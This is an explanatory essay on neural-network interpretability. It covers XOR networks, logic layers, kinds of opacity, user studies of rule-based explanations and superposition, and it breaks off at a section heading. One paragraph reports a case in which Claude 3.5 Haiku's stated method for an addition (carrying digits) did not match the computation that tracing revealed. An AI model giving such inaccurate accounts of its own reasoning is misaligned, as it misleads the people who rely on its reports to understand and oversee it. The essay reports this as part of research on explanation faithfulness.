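# Why Deep Networks' Decisions Are Hard to Explain, and What Logic Layers Can Explain

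## What happens inside a deep network when it makes a decision?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers use these networks for tasks where nobody can write down good rules, such as sorting X-ray images into healthy and diseased. They collect images with known diagnoses and train the network, which means running an automatic procedure that adjusts the parameters until the outputs mostly agree with the diagnoses. The trained network then computes an output for each new image using only arithmetic. Here, a "decision" means the output a trained network gives for a particular input, and does not imply deliberation.

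Anyone who has a network's parameters can print every calculation behind a decision, but the printout rarely helps explain it. A doctor who wants to know why a network classified an image as diseased would get millions of multiplications. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar writes that a person has no chance of following them from input to prediction. One response is to build logic into the network. A logic layer is a part of a network whose units compute relations such as AND, OR and NOT, or can at least be read that way, so a decision can come with a formula instead of a list of numbers. Judging what such a formula explains takes some knowledge of both networks and logic, and a very small example is the easiest way to introduce them together.

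### Units, weights and layers

A network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. It then applies a fixed activation function to the sum, and the result is the unit's activation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and bias 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. The example uses the sigmoid activation function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1 and turns 0.87 into about 0.70. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a simpler and very common choice. It keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so 0.87 would stay 0.87.

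A network's parameters are its weights and biases. After training, these stay fixed, while the activations change from input to input.

Units are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the input, and each later layer works on the activations of the one before it. The last layer is the output layer, and those before it are the hidden layers. The number of layers is the network's depth, hence the "deep" in deep learning. Without the activation function, a hundred layers could compute no more than one. Each layer would only multiply its input x by a table of weights W and add biases b, so two layers in a row would give W2(W1x + b1) + b2. Multiplied out, that is again one table of weights times x plus one list of biases.

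In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the output layer produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. In a six-class example from Jurafsky and Martin, the highest score, 3.2, becomes a probability of 0.74, and the second highest, 1.2, becomes 0.10. The decision is usually the class with the highest probability.

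### A network small enough to follow

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs a and b, each either 0 or 1, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute XOR if it outputs 1 when its weighted sum wa + vb + c is above 0 and outputs 0 otherwise. Here w and v are the weights and c is the bias. Input (0,0) must give 0, so c ≤ 0. Inputs (1,0) and (0,1) must give 1, so w + c > 0 and v + c > 0. Adding the last two gives w + v + 2c > 0, and therefore w + v + c > −c ≥ 0. The unit therefore outputs 1 on (1,1), where XOR is 0.

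Two layers are enough. The following network has two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(a + b)

h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

y = h1 − 2 × h2

| a | b | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row the sum inside h2 is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. In the last row h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. (Jurafsky and Martin, who take the network from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, put a ReLU on the output too, which makes no difference to these four results.)

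This network is easy to understand. The unit h1 counts how many inputs are on, h2 is 1 only when both are on, and the output equals the count except when both are on, when it is 0. The hidden layer also makes the problem easier by giving inputs (0,1) and (1,0) the same hidden values, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so one more weighted sum is enough to separate them from the other two inputs.

### The same function in logic

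Propositional logic deals with statements that are either true or false and with the connectives that join them. NOT reverses a statement's truth value. AND gives true when both of its statements are true, and OR gives true when at least one is. A truth table can define any connective by listing its output for every combination of inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Two inputs have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tables, all of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023). XOR is one of the sixteen, and the columns a, b and y above are its truth table.

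A mechanical recipe turns any truth table into a formula. For each row where the output is 1, write an AND of all the inputs, with NOT in front of those that are 0 in that row. Then join the results with OR. XOR has two such rows, and they give

(a and not b) or (not a and b).

A formula of this shape, an OR of ANDs, is in disjunctive normal form. Since the recipe works on any table, every formula of propositional logic has an equivalent in this form. (A table with no 1 in its output column needs a dummy such as "a and not a".)

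The recipe for turning a truth table into a formula often gives a longer formula than necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to a table with three inputs and gets (A and B and C) or (A and B and not C) or (not A and B and not C). The shorter formula (A and B) or (B and not C) has the same truth table. A bigger problem is that the table doubles in length with each added input. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that checking a model row by row is infeasible. Even a model that takes 10-by-10 images, with each pixel either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

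The tie between units and logic is as old as neural networks. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts proposed a simplified model of the biological neuron that they could describe in propositional logic. A threshold unit with weights 1 and 1 computes AND if its bias is −1 and OR if its bias is 0. Still, a formula can have the same truth table as a network without describing how the network gets there. Here is a second network for XOR:

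k1 = ReLU(a − b)

k2 = ReLU(b − a)

y = k1 + k2

When the inputs are 0 or 1, k1 in the second network is exactly "a and not b" and k2 is "not a and b", so the formula matches that network step by step. No unit in the first network represents "a and not b". That network counts the inputs that are 1, then cancels the count if both are. The two networks have the same truth table and therefore the same formula, but they can differ on inputs between 0 and 1. When a = b = 0.5, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, and the formula doesn't cover that case.

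### Training and inference

Unlike the hand-chosen weights above, the weights in a real network come from training. They start as small random numbers. The training program runs an example through the network, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The program moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more examples, usually in small batches and in random order.

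Suppose the first XOR network had the weight −1 where it should have −2. On input (1,1) it would output 2 − 1 = 1, when the right answer is 0. The squared-error loss is then 1, and its slope with respect to this weight is 2. Subtracting a quarter of the slope from the weight changes it from −1 to −1.5, and the output falls to 0.5. The next step takes the weight to −1.75 and the output to 0.25. If the other weights stay fixed, each step halves the error. Training adjusts all the parameters this way at once, and modern networks have millions or billions of them.

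Inference means running the trained network on an input with its weights fixed. Explaining inference is different from explaining training. A radiologist might justify a diagnosis by pointing to a shadow on the scan or by citing earlier patients whose scans looked the same. Similarly, we can explain a network's decision by pointing to features of the input, which concerns inference, or to similar examples it learned from, which concerns training.

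A model can be opaque in two ways. It is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to its output. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its parameters. Both definitions assume that the experts have full access, so a company's secrecy about its model is a different problem. A lucky reading of one decision would not be enough to make a model transparent, because the explanation has to hold in general.

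A model can be opaque in one way and clear in the other. The XOR network is not inference-opaque, because one sentence can explain its behaviour on all four inputs. But if someone had trained it and kept no record, it would be training-opaque, even with only nine parameters. Training might have produced either the counting network or the other one, depending on the random start and the order of the examples, and the final weights would not show which examples had changed which weights, or how. Large networks are commonly opaque in both ways, though whether their size causes inference opacity is a separate question.

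### Kinds of explanation

Much confusion comes from treating different kinds of explanation as the same. Molnar first distinguishes them by when they enter the process. Some models, such as short decision trees and linear regressions with few terms, are readable by design because the training algorithm only searches among models of that readable type. Post hoc explanations come from methods applied to a model after training. Molnar warns that the distinction is blurry. Multiplying each input of a linear regression by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, which most people classify as post hoc. Logic layers can also fit both categories, since some of them yield their formula only after a further extraction step.

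Explanations also differ in how much they cover. The XOR formula is global because it covers everything the network does on inputs of 0 and 1. A local explanation covers one decision. For the output 1 on input (1,0), it might be "a is on and b is off", or the counterfactual "with b on, the output would have been 0".

Local explanations can go wrong even on a function this simple. Shapley values share out a decision among the inputs by switching the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each one brings. For the decision on (1,1), starting from (0,0), a raises the output by 1 if it goes first and lowers it by 1 if it goes second. Its average is therefore 0, and so is b's, although flipping either input would change the decision. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) conjectures that a function has useful local explanations for all inputs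 only if it is simple. The paper proves several results in that direction, for example that counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that Shapley-based ones are informative for shallow decision trees.

Whether an explanation works also depends on who receives it, and Barbiero and colleagues make this part of their definition of an interpretable model. Their definition compares two ways of reaching an answer. One runs the model and translates its output into the user's terms. The other translates the input into the user's terms and lets the user work out the answer. If the two always give the same answer, the model is interpretable for that user. If they agree on only some inputs, it is partly interpretable. For example, whether a user can predict the XOR network perfectly depends on whether they understand the idea of "exactly one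 of the two."

For logic layers, the most important distinction is between explanations that persuade and explanations that match the computation. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who in 2020 separated plausible explanations from faithful ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine to produce the output. It doesn't have to list every multiplication. Faithfulness requires more than fidelity, which measures only how often an explanation gives the same output as the model. The XOR formula has perfect fidelity to both small networks on the four inputs, but it describes the inner steps of only the second.

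A faithful explanation is limited to describing the model, not the world, as *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) explains. If an X-ray network relies on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image, the faithful explanation is the stamp, even if the stamp has little to do with disease.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can generate reasons for their own answers. Those reasons come from further runs of the same network, and nothing guarantees that they match the activations that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues recount a 2025 case in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59. It relied partly on features that act like a lookup table for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it got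 the answer, its explanation described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

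## Is size what makes a network's decisions hard to follow?

The first XOR network has nine parameters, and one sentence explains what it does. A network with a billion parameters does the same kind of arithmetic, yet nobody can sum it up that way. The number of parameters is the obvious suspect, but there are others. Anders Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, examines five properties that philosophers and computer scientists have blamed for opacity:

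- size, meaning the number of parameters;
- continuity, meaning that units pass on real numbers and not just true or false;
- nonlinearity, meaning that the output is not simply a weighted sum of the inputs;
- instrumentality, meaning that the parameters have no defined meaning;
- incrementality, meaning that training uses small batches of examples in a particular order.

Logic layers deal with some of these problems. They aim to replace real numbers with true and false values, and some work on named concepts. Neither change makes a network smaller, so if size is the problem, a logic layer will help only when its formulas are short.

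### Adding one property at a time

One way to find the culprit would be to remove a property from a deep network and see whether the network becomes clear. That fails if there are two culprits. Søgaard compares it to a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, where shortening the sentences won't make the book easy. His own test runs in the other direction: take a model that people already find transparent, add one property, and see whether the model becomes opaque. (A reviewer of the paper recognised this as Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in one respect.)

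He starts from two kinds of model. One is the decision tree, a set of nested if-else questions learned from data. His example tree sorts coloured objects. If the object is red, the answer is 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. If it is blue, the answers are swapped. This is XOR again, with "red" and "box" as the two inputs.

The other model, Naive Bayes, picks a class based on how common each feature is in each class. Suppose the two classes are equally frequent, and boxes make up 90% of class 1 and 50% of class 0. For a box, the model compares 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and picks class 1. For a cylinder, it compares 0.05 with 0.25 and picks class 0. Each additional feature adds a factor to the product, as if features were independent within a class. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so Naive Bayes is a linear model and, like a single threshold unit, cannot compute XOR.

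### The verdicts

A transparent model becomes opaque when it gets large enough. Most people would get lost in a decision tree with thousands of nested conditions, even if every condition is easy to read. Naive Bayes is a less obvious case, because it treats features as independent, so someone could go through a million of them one at a time and pick out the few that matter. Søgaard answers that often more than a few matter. For example, a model that judges film reviews might find four positive words and two negative ones in a 50-word review, and eight and four in a 100-word review. "These eight words outweigh these four" still explains the second decision, though crudely. As the reviews get longer, the relevant words outnumber what short-term memory can hold, and no shorter list would explain the decision as well. Søgaard connects this with the philosopher Humphreys, who in 2009 called a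 process epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that matter for justifying claims based on it.

Continuous values do not in themselves make a model opaque. Naive Bayes computes with real numbers, and small versions of it are transparent. This doesn't depend on people's everyday intuitions about probabilities, because a small decision tree that tests whether someone is above a certain height and older than 15 also uses continuous inputs and is easy to follow. Søgaard points out that if continuity is not a source of opacity, then converting a network to binary values will not make it transparent. A logic layer with a million gates would be as hard to follow as a tree with a million tests.

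Nonlinearity doesn't by itself make a model hard to follow either, since decision trees are nonlinear and can still be followed. The ReLU function is no harder to understand than a simple income tax, where nothing is due below a threshold and a fixed rate applies to income above it. Chains of such functions take more work, as Søgaard shows with a two-step example. Let f be 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and x otherwise, and let g be 4f + 3 if f is above 15, and x otherwise. With a little patience, one can work out that g is x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. Longer chains are harder, but a long chain is a large model, so Søgaard attributes the extra difficulty to size.

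The philosopher Zerilli disagrees about nonlinearity. In 2022 he called a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can at least inspect it piece by piece. On this view a huge linear model is intelligible but not fathomable, and a deep network is neither. Søgaard replies with the example of a small nonlinear tree on top of a small Naive Bayes model. The tree outputs "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. Zerilli would have to call this unintelligible, although it is simple enough for a child to use. This is a good argument against linearity as the dividing line, but Zerilli's distinction still captures a real difference. In a huge linear model, the word "awful" contributes the same amount in every review, whereas in a deep network its contribution depends on the other words, so there may be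 no single answer that holds for every review.

Incrementality cannot matter for inference at all. A random number generator could, with a tiny probability, produce exactly the parameters that training produced. The two networks would be identical and therefore equally hard to follow, although one of them has never seen any data. (Søgaard does hold incremental training responsible for training-opacity, which is a separate problem.)

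The remaining explanation is instrumentality, meaning that a hidden unit stands for nothing anyone has defined, whereas a question in a decision tree is about a feature of the object, such as its colour. Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2021 that this is why networks are opaque. Søgaard answers that scientists routinely use compound and hidden variables. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density. A hidden unit that combines two inputs is no stranger than these, and a small tree stays transparent even if one of its questions is about mass. People also regard simple clustering methods as transparent, even though the groups need not correspond to anything with a name.

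Søgaard argues that the combination of all five properties cannot explain why all deep networks are opaque, because some use binary parameters and some have no nonlinear activation functions. He also lists five other learning algorithms that are large, instrumental and incremental. One of them, the online random forest, combines many decision trees and updates them as data arrive, and he considers small versions of it transparent. He found no small inference-opaque models in the literature, and he proposes as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. He does not claim to have proved that size is the only source of this opacity.

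Creel distinguished three kinds of opacity in 2020: functional opacity concerns the algorithm, structural opacity the software, and run opacity the hardware. Søgaard considers the hypothesis only for functional opacity. A nine-parameter network could still give a wrong output because of a programming bug or a faulty chip, and its small size wouldn't help anyone find out which was the cause.

### Small models with meaningless variables

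Mass is a compound variable that is easy to understand, because it has a name and most people know roughly what it is. Suppose instead that a logic layer produces the formula (a and not b) or (not a and b), where a means that hidden unit 3,117 is above 0.4 and b means that hidden unit 88 is above 0.2. This formula is as short as the previous one, but a radiologist who reads it learns nothing about why the network classified an X-ray as diseased.

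Søgaard anticipates the objection. He grants that a variable can be hard to understand if it is a complicated function of many inputs, but he attributes the difficulty to the size of that function. Unit 3,117 might depend on thousands of pixels through millions of weights, and a model is not small once those weights are counted. This reply is fair, but it is awkward for logic layers. Putting a short formula on top of a large network makes the last step easy to follow but leaves the rest of the model as large and as hard to follow as it was.

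The reply works less well when the reader doesn't know what the inputs mean. Suppose a bank removes the column names from its data for privacy and trains a tree that refuses a loan if V3 is above 0.2 and V7 is below 1.1. The tree has two questions and no hidden network, so an expert can say exactly which values led to a refusal, but can't tell the applicant anything useful. Søgaard could answer that the missing information is about the data, not the model, since he considers only what happens inside the model. Barbiero and colleagues tie interpretability to the user's own terms, so they would have to call the tree uninterpretable for anyone who doesn't know what V3 is. The hypothesis therefore holds for following the steps of a decision but is doubtful for understanding what the steps are about.

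Boge (2022), in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, places the problem closer to this second question. He separates how-opacity, which concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what the network has learned. He holds that what-opacity is unique to deep networks and cannot be reduced to how-opacity. Søgaard observes that inference-opacity is not unique to deep networks, because researchers also attribute it to other complex models. He concludes that what-opacity and inference-opacity must differ if Boge is right, but he doesn't work out how. One plausible difference is that people can trace a computation without knowing what its variables correspond to in the world. If so, Boge and Søgaard could each be right about their own question.

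Size is also hard to measure. Søgaard concedes in a footnote that parameters are not all alike, and that one architecture may need a million where another needs a thousand. He mentions decision problems that take 2^(N−1) + 1 units in a network with one hidden layer but far fewer in a deeper one. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the N inputs are 1, is a standard case. With two inputs it is XOR, and its disjunctive normal form, which uses only AND, OR and NOT, has two ANDs. With ten inputs it has 512 ANDs, each with ten terms. Yet "an odd number of inputs are on" explains the function completely, so the length of an explanation depends on the vocabulary available for it. This weakens the hypothesis somewhat, because if a model counts as large whenever its variables are hard to describe, size and meaning are no longer separate explanations for why its decisions are hard to follow.

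### Short summaries and faithful ones

If size is to blame, the remedy is to describe the network with something smaller. Søgaard notes that some pruning methods can remove 95% of a network's parameters with only a small loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000, which is too many for people to follow. They need a summary, and summaries lose information. He compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a one-page summary has to leave out most of the book and a half-page summary even more. Researchers on text summarisation call this the trade-off between abstractiveness and faithfulness.

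For networks, Søgaard writes the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

(sum of the differences between the summary's outputs and the network's outputs) + λ × (number of non-zero parameters in the summary)

The number λ sets how much a shorter summary is worth. Suppose we test three candidate summaries on 1,000 inputs and count each disagreement with the network as 1.

| Terms in the summary | Disagreements | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 10 |
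|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 103 | 130 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 140 |
| 50 | 5 | 55 | 505 |

The ten-term summary scores better with λ = 1, and the three-term one scores better with λ = 10. The formula makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to pick λ, and a sensible value depends on how much people can read.

The formula also compares only outputs, so the "faithfulness" it measures is really fidelity. A summary can have perfect fidelity and still misdescribe a network's inner steps, as with the XOR formula and the counting network.

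*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) starts from equations learned on four financial datasets and simplifies them in stages, ending with scorecards and simple tallies of points for and against. Some of the simpler rules still classified well but no longer reproduced the original model's outputs. The 36 people who assessed the results found the simplified versions easier, though the version they preferred to use varied with their profession. A simple rule can therefore be accurate and readable but still be a poor account of the model it came from, and a user who checks only its accuracy would miss this.

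The length of a rule-based explanation also depends heavily on the method, and only some are short enough to give in conversation. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares ways of replacing a random forest with a smaller tree or set of rules. On regression tasks, where the output is a number, the most compact method that still produced any rules used three or four decisions, while another reached 671 in one simulation. On classification tasks, the first method used two to five decisions and the second used 25 to 76.

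### Compared with a doctor

Opacity matters in practice only if there is a more transparent alternative, and for many decisions the alternative is a person. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, comes to her with breathing problems at night, and she diagnoses sleep apnea. Eric noticed her looking at his eyebrows and complains, but it is hard to see how anyone could determine whether they influenced her diagnosis. Mary may not know about her own bias, and psychologists have found that people's reports about their own reasons can be unreliable. Even a perfect brain scanner would only produce an explanation in terms of billions of neurons.

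In contrast, all of a network's computations are available. Søgaard concludes that deep networks are less opaque than humans in practice, because both are too complex but humans are also inaccessible. He allows that there may be other reasons to prefer a human, such as better performance, legal status or dignity.

The comparison is right about access, but having access to a network doesn't mean understanding it. By Søgaard's own definition, which assumes that experts can inspect everything, both Mary and a large network are inference-opaque. The network's practical advantage is that someone can rerun it on Eric's record with the eyebrows changed, as often as they like, without earlier runs affecting later ones. Nobody can do that with Mary. Rerunning the network would show whether the eyebrows made a difference in this case, but not how the network weighed them against everything else.

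### What happens when people read rules

Søgaard's hypothesis rests mainly on what researchers generally consider transparent. For a long time, they had little evidence about what readers can follow. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) quotes Pazzani, who complained in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Several experiments have since tested this, and their results support a more limited claim than that smaller models are easier to understand.

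Layout mattered as well as length. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues had people answer questions about credit decisions using tables, trees or rules, and measured their accuracy, speed and confidence. People preferred the decision tables and answered more accurately with them. A table, a tree and a set of rules can all express the same function, so counting terms alone would miss this difference.

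The most detailed measurements of the effect of length come from Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and told them about a machine learning system that recommends meals or medicines to aliens. The researchers chose aliens because nobody has prior opinions about what aliens should eat. Participants saw rules written as ORs of ANDs, with food or drug categories as outputs. They had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation, or work out whether a change in the situation would change the answer. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one thing at a time: the number of lines (two, five or ten), the number of terms in each output (two or five), the number of newly defined concepts (one to five), or the number of times each condition appeared.

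| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The figures for repetition were not statistically significant, and those for lines and terms were significant in only one of the two domains after correction for multiple tests. The effect of new concepts was clear in both. At these rates, going from two lines to ten would add eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five would add about 24. In the experiments on length, questions about a changed situation took 14 to 21 seconds longer than prediction questions, a larger difference than eight additional lines would make.

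Lage and colleagues had expected that naming a recurring condition and then using the name would save time, but it added 8 to 13 seconds compared with writing out the condition wherever it occurred. They suspect that the definitions made the rules harder to scan. In an earlier version of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) had similarly found that people did better with one complicated line than with several simple lines that each defined a new idea. Methods that build explanations from learned concepts may have the same problem, although a familiar concept such as "has a yellow head" should be easier to use than one that the reader has just met.

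None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so any added difficulty probably made them slower instead. They also removed everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900. The results therefore come from people who could already read such rules.

Students using real learned models showed a similar pattern in speed. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 66 students who had passed a test on rules used several rule-based models to predict credit card cases. With the most compact model, they needed less than half the time they needed with models from two of the older methods, and their accuracy matched the best. The compact model also used a different notation, in which one condition can list several values, so its length may not be the only reason students were faster.

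### Following a model and catching its mistakes

People usually want an explanation for some further purpose, such as noticing when a model is wrong, and here the evidence is less encouraging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw either no model or one of four versions. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The versions made the same predictions in almost every case, so any difference in behaviour between them had to come from the presentation.

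As expected, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, which supports the idea that a small, open model is easier to follow. But although its estimates were better than their own, they did not rely on it more than others relied on the hidden eight-feature model. They did say they were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

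Transparency made it harder for people to correct one of the model's mistakes. One apartment in the experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. The coefficients showed the cause of the mistake, but people who could see them corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national average gave the same result.

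The later experiments point to information overload. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model's, those with the open model corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the open model's disadvantage essentially disappeared. People found the eight-feature model with visible coefficients the hardest to predict, and their price estimates were least accurate when they used it. Eight features is very few by machine learning standards, so a model can be small enough for an expert to explain completely and still give an ordinary user more information than they can use well.

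*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested people on even smaller explanations. The researchers trained small neural networks to judge wine quality and whether mushrooms are edible, each from six attributes. They then approximated each network with a decision tree or a list of weights. The 340 participants had to predict the network's answers, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes from memory. Another 300 people failed a simple comprehension check and did not take part. The researchers chose the cases so that the explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time. Anyone who followed the tree without errors would therefore have scored 90%.

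With the tree in front of them, participants scored 78.7% on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine, where guessing would give 50%. From memory they scored 63.9% on both, a drop of more than ten percentage points, even though no path in the trees had more than three questions. Weights were easier to remember, and people who had learned them scored 72.3% on wine without the explanation on screen. On mushrooms, with the explanation on screen, the tree worked better than the weights, 78.7% against 65.6%. The researchers give two likely reasons, that the mushroom data are less linear and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. When participants had to change one attribute of a wine to change the network's answer, only 26.8% of attempts succeeded with the tree and 43.6% with the weights.

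The study also compared trees of depth two with trees of depth three, and three weights with six, and found no significant effect of complexity. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, since going from two questions to three is a small change. But it suggests that when explanations are short enough, how well their form matches the data matters more than an extra term or two.

Shortening a rule can also remove what made it sensible. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*, give the example of a rule that a review is positive if it contains the word "is". The rule is easy to follow, but people wouldn't accept it as a reason. Conversely, a path through a decision tree can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary conditions, according to a proof cited in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025). Suppose a tree for "a or b"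 tests b first. For an input with a on and b off, the path reads "b is off and a is on", although a alone guarantees the output. A reader could wrongly conclude that b had to be off. This is also a problem for Søgaard's starting point, because even a small tree can mislead someone who reads only the path.

### Can people handle seven to nine terms?

Many people who design explanations assume that readers can follow an explanation with about seven to nine terms. The number comes from the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Miller's items are chunks, and a chunk can contain several smaller pieces of information. Lage and colleagues illustrate this with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are nine items for someone who doesn't recognise them and three for someone who reads CIA, FBI and NSA.

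The limit applies to memory, and a reader with the formula on the page doesn't have to memorise it. Participants in the alien experiments worked with up to ten lines and up to five terms in each output, well above nine terms in total. They took longer to answer, but their accuracy did not fall significantly. The researchers tested only a few lengths, so they could have missed a sudden change between them, but the results give no evidence of a threshold at seven or nine. People who do have to rely on memory have trouble with much less, as the 63.9% scores with three-question trees show.

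*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) uses a more generous standard, counting a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. This is closer to how people use written explanations, though it gives little indication of how long they will need or what mistakes they will make. A fixed limit on terms also treats all terms as equal, but in the alien experiments, one unfamiliar concept slowed readers about as much as five extra lines.

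## Why are the abstractions a network learns hard to put into words?

In the alien experiments, new concepts slowed readers down even though each one came with a definition, and a deep network's hidden units have no definitions at all. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run the network on many inputs and look at the ones that activate the unit strongly. In an image network, units in early layers usually respond to edges and patches of colour. Later units combine these into curves and textures, and units further on combine those into parts of objects, such as eyes and wheels.

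A feature is a property that a network represents in its activations. Some features match a concept that people have a name for, but ordinary training doesn't require this, because two networks that reach the same outputs through different features get the same loss. Suppose a layer with no activation function holds p, for "has pointed ears", and w, for "has whiskers", and the next layer computes a cat score of 3p + w. Another network could hold s = p + w and d = p − w instead. People have no word for d, which is the ears value minus the whiskers value, but the network can use it to compute the same score as 2s + d, because 2(p + w) + (p − w) = 3p + w.

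An activation function makes such swaps harder. If the units for s and d apply ReLU, an animal with p = 0.2 and w = 1 gives s = 1.2 and d = 0, and so does an animal with p = 0.6 and w = 0.6. The second network therefore gives both animals the same cat score, although their scores should be 1.6 and 2.4. This gives researchers some reason to expect individual units with activation functions, rather than arbitrary mixtures of them, to be natural building blocks.

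The abstractions a network learns can be hard to put into words for different reasons. One unit may respond to several unrelated things, so no single word fits it. A network may also spread one feature over many units, so nobody will find it by looking at the units one by one. Even when one unit represents a single feature, there may be no human word for that feature. Better tools can help separate features that share units, but a feature that matches no existing word would still be hard to describe.

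### Storing three features in two units

The standard example of a hidden unit, or neuron, that responds to several unrelated things comes from Inception v1, an early image-recognition network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a single neuron in it that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and for years their leading explanation was superposition. On this view, a network that needs more features than it has units stores several features in the same units, which causes some interference between them.

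Take a layer with two units and no activation function that has to store three features, A, B and C. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the features by multiplying each direction by its feature's strength and adding the results. To recover A's strength, a later unit multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in A's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. Other units do the same for B and C. Multiplying and adding in this way gives 1 for a direction with itself and −0.5 for two different directions. The reading for A is therefore A's strength minus half the combined strength of B and C, or 0 if that is negative.

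| Strengths of A, B, C | Activations of the two units | Sums before ReLU | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readings are exact, because ReLU removes the interference. When A and B are both at full strength, each reading drops by half, and if B is weak enough, its reading drops to zero. When all three are present at full strength, they cancel out, and later layers can't distinguish them from an empty input. Whether the arrangement is worth it depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000. This rises to half of all inputs if each feature is present in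 half of them.

The first unit is polysemantic, because A raises it and B and C lower it. The same arrangement also spreads B across both units. Larger layers can represent many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows very quickly with the number of units, and features in such directions barely interfere with each other.

### How sparse autoencoders try to separate features

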